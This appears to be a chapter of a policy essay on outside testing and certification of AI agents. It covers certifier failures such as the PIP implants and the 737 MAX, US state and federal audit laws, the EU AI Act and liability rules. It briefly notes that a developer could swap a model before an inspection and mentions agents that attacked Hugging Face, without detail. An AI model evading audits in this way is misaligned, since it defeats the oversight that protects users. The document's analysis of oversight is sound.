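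EU rules required TÜV Rheinland to examine the implants' design file, assess PIP's quality system and return periodically to check that the company followed it. The rules allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not clearly require them. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight visits it made between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each one. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or examine PIP's business records.

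Comparing the amount of approved gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud, because PIP controlled what inspectors saw in the factory but not its supplier's invoices. Comparing the purchasing agent's log with the bank statement works for the same reason.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland owed the women anything. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued it for 40,000 euros. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all steps necessary to find out. The court left the question of damages to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In another case in 2020, the German court accepted that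 certifiers can in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back for further findings. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland was a large, established certifier that a German authority had approved for this work. The approval showed that it could inspect PIP properly, but didn't ensure that it would. EU law now requires certifiers of high-risk medical devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years. A certifier of purchasing agents would need to check much more often, because a developer can swap the model overnight and restore it before a visit.

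A regulator that delegates its work also needs enough expertise to understand what it is delegating. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's own designs on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that the regulator's oversight had failed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents with delegated powers said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress has since required the regulator to approve these employees individually. Because Boeing employed them, the case is a stronger argument against developers certifying themselves under government supervision than against outside certifiers.

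### Approved testers in California and Connecticut

California passed two laws on AI testers in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to have its agent tested. The first, SB 813, sets up a way for the state to approve testers, which the law calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). The statute, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. At the pace Kalkar and colleagues cite, leading developers will each have released about eight more models by then.

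An IVO can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The agency has to consider whether an applicant meets these criteria. It can suspend an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity, among other reasons. The agency must also publish its criteria and state on its website that they don't amount to a state endorsement of any AI system.

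SB 813 refers to systems or models "in operation", so an IVO could assess the purchasing agent at a particular deployer. A bad finding has no consequence under the law. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to publish its findings.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it examines controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an AIUC-1 audit that a developer buys to impress customers would probably not be covered.

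A registered auditor can't have an interest in the company it audits that would be expected to impair its judgment, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. It can't assess work it designed. Anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months, or who is negotiating for a job there, can't work on the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends, so auditors who hope to work there still have a reason to be lenient.

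The auditor must also tell the company what it couldn't examine and which evidence was missing, and keep its documentation for ten years. For the purchasing agent, an auditor who never saw the bank records would have to say so. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law gives the public no right to read it.

Registration is mostly paperwork. An auditor submits a description of its services, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency doesn't have to test those claims. It can investigate when somebody reports a violation, and can remove the auditor from the register after hearing its response. Unlike the PCAOB, it has no duty to inspect completed audits, so it will depend on complaints from people who can rarely tell that an audit was bad. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation.

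AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's rules, including the AICPA's code of conduct. California's accountancy board would handle the agency's findings against them. This spares accountants a second set of rules, and their licence is worth more to them than a place on a register. But the profession's rules were written for other kinds of audit, and the AICPA now also promotes AI audits with AIUC.

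Connecticut's pilot involves the state more directly. Kalkar and colleagues report that a law passed in May 2026 lets the Department of Consumer Protection choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. The IVOs therefore can't attract clients by lowering the requirements. Taking part is voluntary, and developers whose systems pass receive "evidentiary support" in a civil case. The purchasing agent's developer would have a reason to apply if it expected customers to sue.

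With only five testers, Connecticut could also have some of their work repeated. A pilot that sent the same agent to two IVOs and published how often they agreed would provide evidence that regulators aren't set up to collect under any other American law. Virginia is only studying the idea, and a bill in Ohio would license IVOs to assess whichever risks they choose.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

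Illinois's SB 315 applies to large frontier developers, the big companies that train the most advanced models. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no such requirement.

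No agency approves the auditors. The law sets requirements for their competence and for screening out conflicts of interest, and Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be financially independent of the developers. But each developer still chooses its own auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year a reason to be lenient.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The bill, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer could presumably pass easily by writing a modest one. The framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale.

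The law also requires audit results to be published, so outsiders should learn more from them than from a California audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Before the governor signed it, The X Radio reported that penalties could reach $3 million per violation. A company that builds purchasing agents on a model it rents would probably never need an audit under this law.

### The federal proposals

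No federal law requires outside testing of AI agents. The most detailed proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and undergo an audit every six months.

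The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the whole AI industry, whereas California considers only independence from the company being assessed. CAISI would also have to find the applicant's methods adequate for every catastrophic risk the draft covers. It would revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to control those risks acceptably.

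The IVO would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules, and would have to report any material limits on what it saw. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell CAISI. CAISI could also order an extra audit to reproduce the first one's results, which is closer to a PCAOB inspection than anything in the state laws.

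The draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day if a developer fails to hire an IVO, refuses access or makes false statements in its post-audit report, but it sets no such fine for a bad finding. The developer has to describe the corrective action it took, "if any". CAISI could write rules requiring correction, so the effect of a bad finding would depend heavily on who ran CAISI.

Audit reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which Americans can request government documents. The exemption makes sense for details such as a working method for attacking a power grid, but it also covers summaries, so the public might not learn which developers had failed an audit.

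This draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers of the purchasing agent lost nearly $100 million to fraud that used a single invoice wording. That loss would be nearly a tenth of the dollar threshold.

The draft would also bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. This might block Illinois's audits, because they mostly concern developers. States could still regulate AI products after release, so a state law requiring tests of purchasing agents would be more likely to remain in force.

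A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER AI Act, has a similar structure. According to Kalkar and colleagues, IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest frontier developers for catastrophic risks every six months. They object that such legislation could produce testers who answer developers' questions very well but are poor at advising other organisations on whether to use a product.

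### The White House accord

In the accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the findings. The text doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, and Desai points out that it also doesn't specify how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could therefore keep its promise of outside review by hiring either a team for two years or a consultant for two weeks.

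Nobody outside the companies approves the assessors. If an assessor finds a serious fault, the internal team is supposed to address it under the board committee's supervision, but there is no legal penalty for failing to do so. The accord covers the safeguards that developers of advanced AI use, so it would apply to the purchasing agent only through its underlying model, if at all.

### Third-party testing in the EU and Britain

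The EU's AI Act has the strictest rule on outside testing for AI systems in use, but the rule covers few of them. Most AI that the Act classes as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants, needs only a self-assessment. Certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, need an outside assessment unless the developer fully applies officially recognised technical standards. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, falls under that product's rules, which often require an outside certifier.

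The EU calls these certifiers notified bodies. National authorities designate them, and the Act bars them from designing the systems they assess or selling advice about them. The developer can choose any qualified notified body and pays it for the assessment. A system that needs a certificate and fails the assessment can't legally go on sale in the EU. Developers and notified bodies that break the rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

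The system isn't running yet. Biometric Update reports that the Dutch accreditation body accredited the German certifier DEKRA in March 2026 to assess biometric AI. Accreditation shows that DEKRA can do the work, but DEKRA can't issue a certificate with legal force until an authority designates it, and it hasn't announced a designation.

Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. The European Commission's AI Office can also test these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which could become important if a developer's own evaluation looked weak. This power applies to models, so it would normally not cover a deployer's payment settings.

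Britain has no equivalent requirement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats testing partly as an industry to encourage. It counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. It projects that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Third-party firms make up a fairly small part of that market.

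The roadmap covers assurance of any AI system, including agents in use, but it doesn't require anyone to get tested or create a licence for testers. It relies on voluntary measures, such as a code of ethics for the profession. The government that published it has since left office. Market growth alone doesn't show that testing is good, since lenient testers also earn revenue.

| Measure | Who must be tested | Who approves the tester | What follows a bad result | Does it cover agents in use? |
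|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Nothing under this law | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | The same agency registers them | Depends on the law the audit was for | Yes, where state law requires controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly | No agency | Possible civil penalties | Only for catastrophic risks |
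| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection | No "evidentiary support" in court | Yes |
| Federal discussion draft | Large frontier developers, twice a year | CAISI | Recommended corrections; fines for obstruction | Only for catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | Nobody | Review by a board committee | Mostly developers' own safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Some biometric systems and regulated products | National authorities | No certificate and no legal sale | Yes, in those categories |
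| UK roadmap | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Yes, but voluntary |

All the compulsory audits in American law, enacted or proposed, are for frontier developers and catastrophic risks, while the laws that could reach an ordinary purchasing agent make audits voluntary. Starting with catastrophes makes sense because no court can compensate for them afterwards. But without outside tests, deployers have few ways to find out whether a particular agent works, and most will never deal directly with a frontier developer's safety team. Kalkar and colleagues would base the duty to test on how an AI system is used, considering how severe and reversible the harm could be and how much the system does on its own. The same model might then need an outside test when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

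### What has to stay public

In *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems from other industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that look inside a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and the developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could do governance and security audits, and tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs. Under this division, a private laboratory could test the purchasing agent by sending it invoices, while a government institute studied whether the underlying model could attack banks.

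Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff. It would need some of them even if private firms did every test, because the government would still have to be able to recognise bad tests.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would delegate more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. For AI purchasing agents, the government might allow one wrong payment in 10,000. One regulator might require a clerk to approve every new bank account, while another might monitor payments in real time. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

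This would let regulators change their methods quickly and pay specialists well. It would also give companies a reason to choose the most efficient regulator, and the licence is supposed to stop them from choosing the most lenient. The licence can do that only if the government can measure the outcome. The government could count wrong payments if deployers had to report them, but they currently don't have to. For catastrophes, which it can't wait to count, it would have to judge the private regulator's methods, and that requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

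New York's emissions inspection stations competed on leniency even though the state set the limits. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would need frequent inspections of its private regulators to avoid the same result.

Some decisions shouldn't be left to a private tester, even a competent one. The federal draft defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have the IVO assess whether the developer has achieved it. How much catastrophic risk to accept for those benefits is a political question, and voters can't remove an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks need testing and let IVOs apply the criteria. A private body also can't force an unwilling company to open its records, or punish it for refusing, unless the law gives it that power.

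Public auditors can also fail to get the evidence they need. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for such data and failed to supply it in a credible, complete and timely form. A law that gives auditors access to a deployer's records should therefore bind the deployer's suppliers too.

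### Objections to government testing

Government laboratories have trouble matching AI companies' pay. Most US federal employees on the general pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Britain's AISI has still recruited well enough to test leading models before release. Some specialists accept less because the work matters to them or because they want access to classified information. But a laboratory that depends on staff who have these motives may struggle to fill the jobs needed for hundreds of routine tests of invoice software.

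Governments can also be slow. California needs until 2029 to open a register of auditors, while AIUC says it updates its standard every quarter. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a public agency has to consult people whom a company can ignore. Still, a certificate based on outdated attacks gives little protection, even if the procedure was fair.

Political pressure may be the hardest problem to solve. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. Four months later, the United States replaced "safety" in its institute's name, and the Commerce Secretary said standards would no longer limit innovators. A public tester would be better able to resist a minister who wanted a domestic company to pass if its director had a fixed term and it had to publish its results.

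Private testing under government supervision doesn't remove this pressure. The federal draft gives one official, CAISI's director, power over every IVO's licence. An administration that wanted easier audits could revoke the strictest tester's licence, or let the most lenient one keep its licence. The draft partly guards against this by having expert panels advise on licences, but the director wouldn't have to follow their advice.

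A government can limit its workload by repeating only a sample of private tests. If CAISI repeated a random 5 percent, it would need far fewer staff than a national laboratory that ran every test, and it would still check some of the work of every busy tester. It could reserve its specialists for tests that involve secret information.

### What a certificate should count for in court

Suppose a fraudster tricks the certified purchasing agent into paying $300,000, and the deployer sues the developer for negligence. The deployer would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the developer would cite its certificate as evidence that it had taken such care.

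The first version of SB 813 would have made certification a strong defence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves a clause under which a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The injured person could have rebutted the presumption, but only with evidence, most of which the developer would have held. The clause covered personal injury and property damage, so it might not have applied to purely financial losses.

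California's legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, the fact that an audit was done to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This resembles the usual American rule that following a regulation is evidence of care but doesn't prove it. The wording also lets a bad audit count against the developer. If an IVO had reported that the agent could be fooled by altered bank details, the deployer could use the report to show that the developer knew about the weakness.

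Supporters of legal protection argue that few developers will volunteer for a strict test if the result can only hurt them. Protection also gives a small company some certainty about what it has to do. Without it, a jury that knows how the fraud worked may think the developer should obviously have foreseen it.

But legal protection can also make a developer less careful about anything the test leaves out. Suppose the developer knows of a fault that has a 10 percent chance of causing a $3 million loss, and a repair costs $200,000. If the developer must pay for the whole loss, the fault costs it $300,000 on average, so the repair is worthwhile. If a certificate halves the developer's chance of losing the lawsuit, the average cost falls to $150,000, and leaving the fault alone is cheaper. But if the certifier tests for the fault and refuses the certificate until the developer repairs it, the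 prospect of protection encourages the repair. The amounts are invented, but the example shows that protection is useful only for hazards that the certifier tested properly.

Protection also makes a certificate more valuable to the developer, who might then pay more for one from a lenient certifier. The case for a presumption would be stronger in Connecticut, where the state chooses the testers and sets the standards, than in a market where a company can write its own standard and sell certificates for it.

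A sensible rule would limit any benefit to the version, tools and hazards the certificate covers. A developer that hid evidence from the certifier or ignored a known fault would lose the benefit. In the case of the $300,000 fraud, a certificate for a version that couldn't make payments would give the developer no benefit.

The deployer might also sue the certifier. American courts have sometimes allowed claims against certifiers. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware held that a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher could sue UL for negligence in approving its design. Two years later a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, which had given the shoes its seal. Neither plaintiff had paid for the approval, and the courts didn't require it.

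The federal draft, by contrast, would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly passed an unsafe model that then destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue it.

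The argument for immunity is that no testing firm could pay for a catastrophe or buy enough insurance to cover one, so unlimited damages might drive away every careful tester. But complete immunity from negligence claims weakens the certifier's incentive to be honest. In the earlier example, a certifier that stood to lose $5 million came out ahead by lying only if the chance of discovery was below 3 percent. If $3 million of that loss were damages and the law abolished them, the threshold would rise to 7.5 percent. Capping damages at an amount testers can insure would keep more of the incentive and still let them accept the work.
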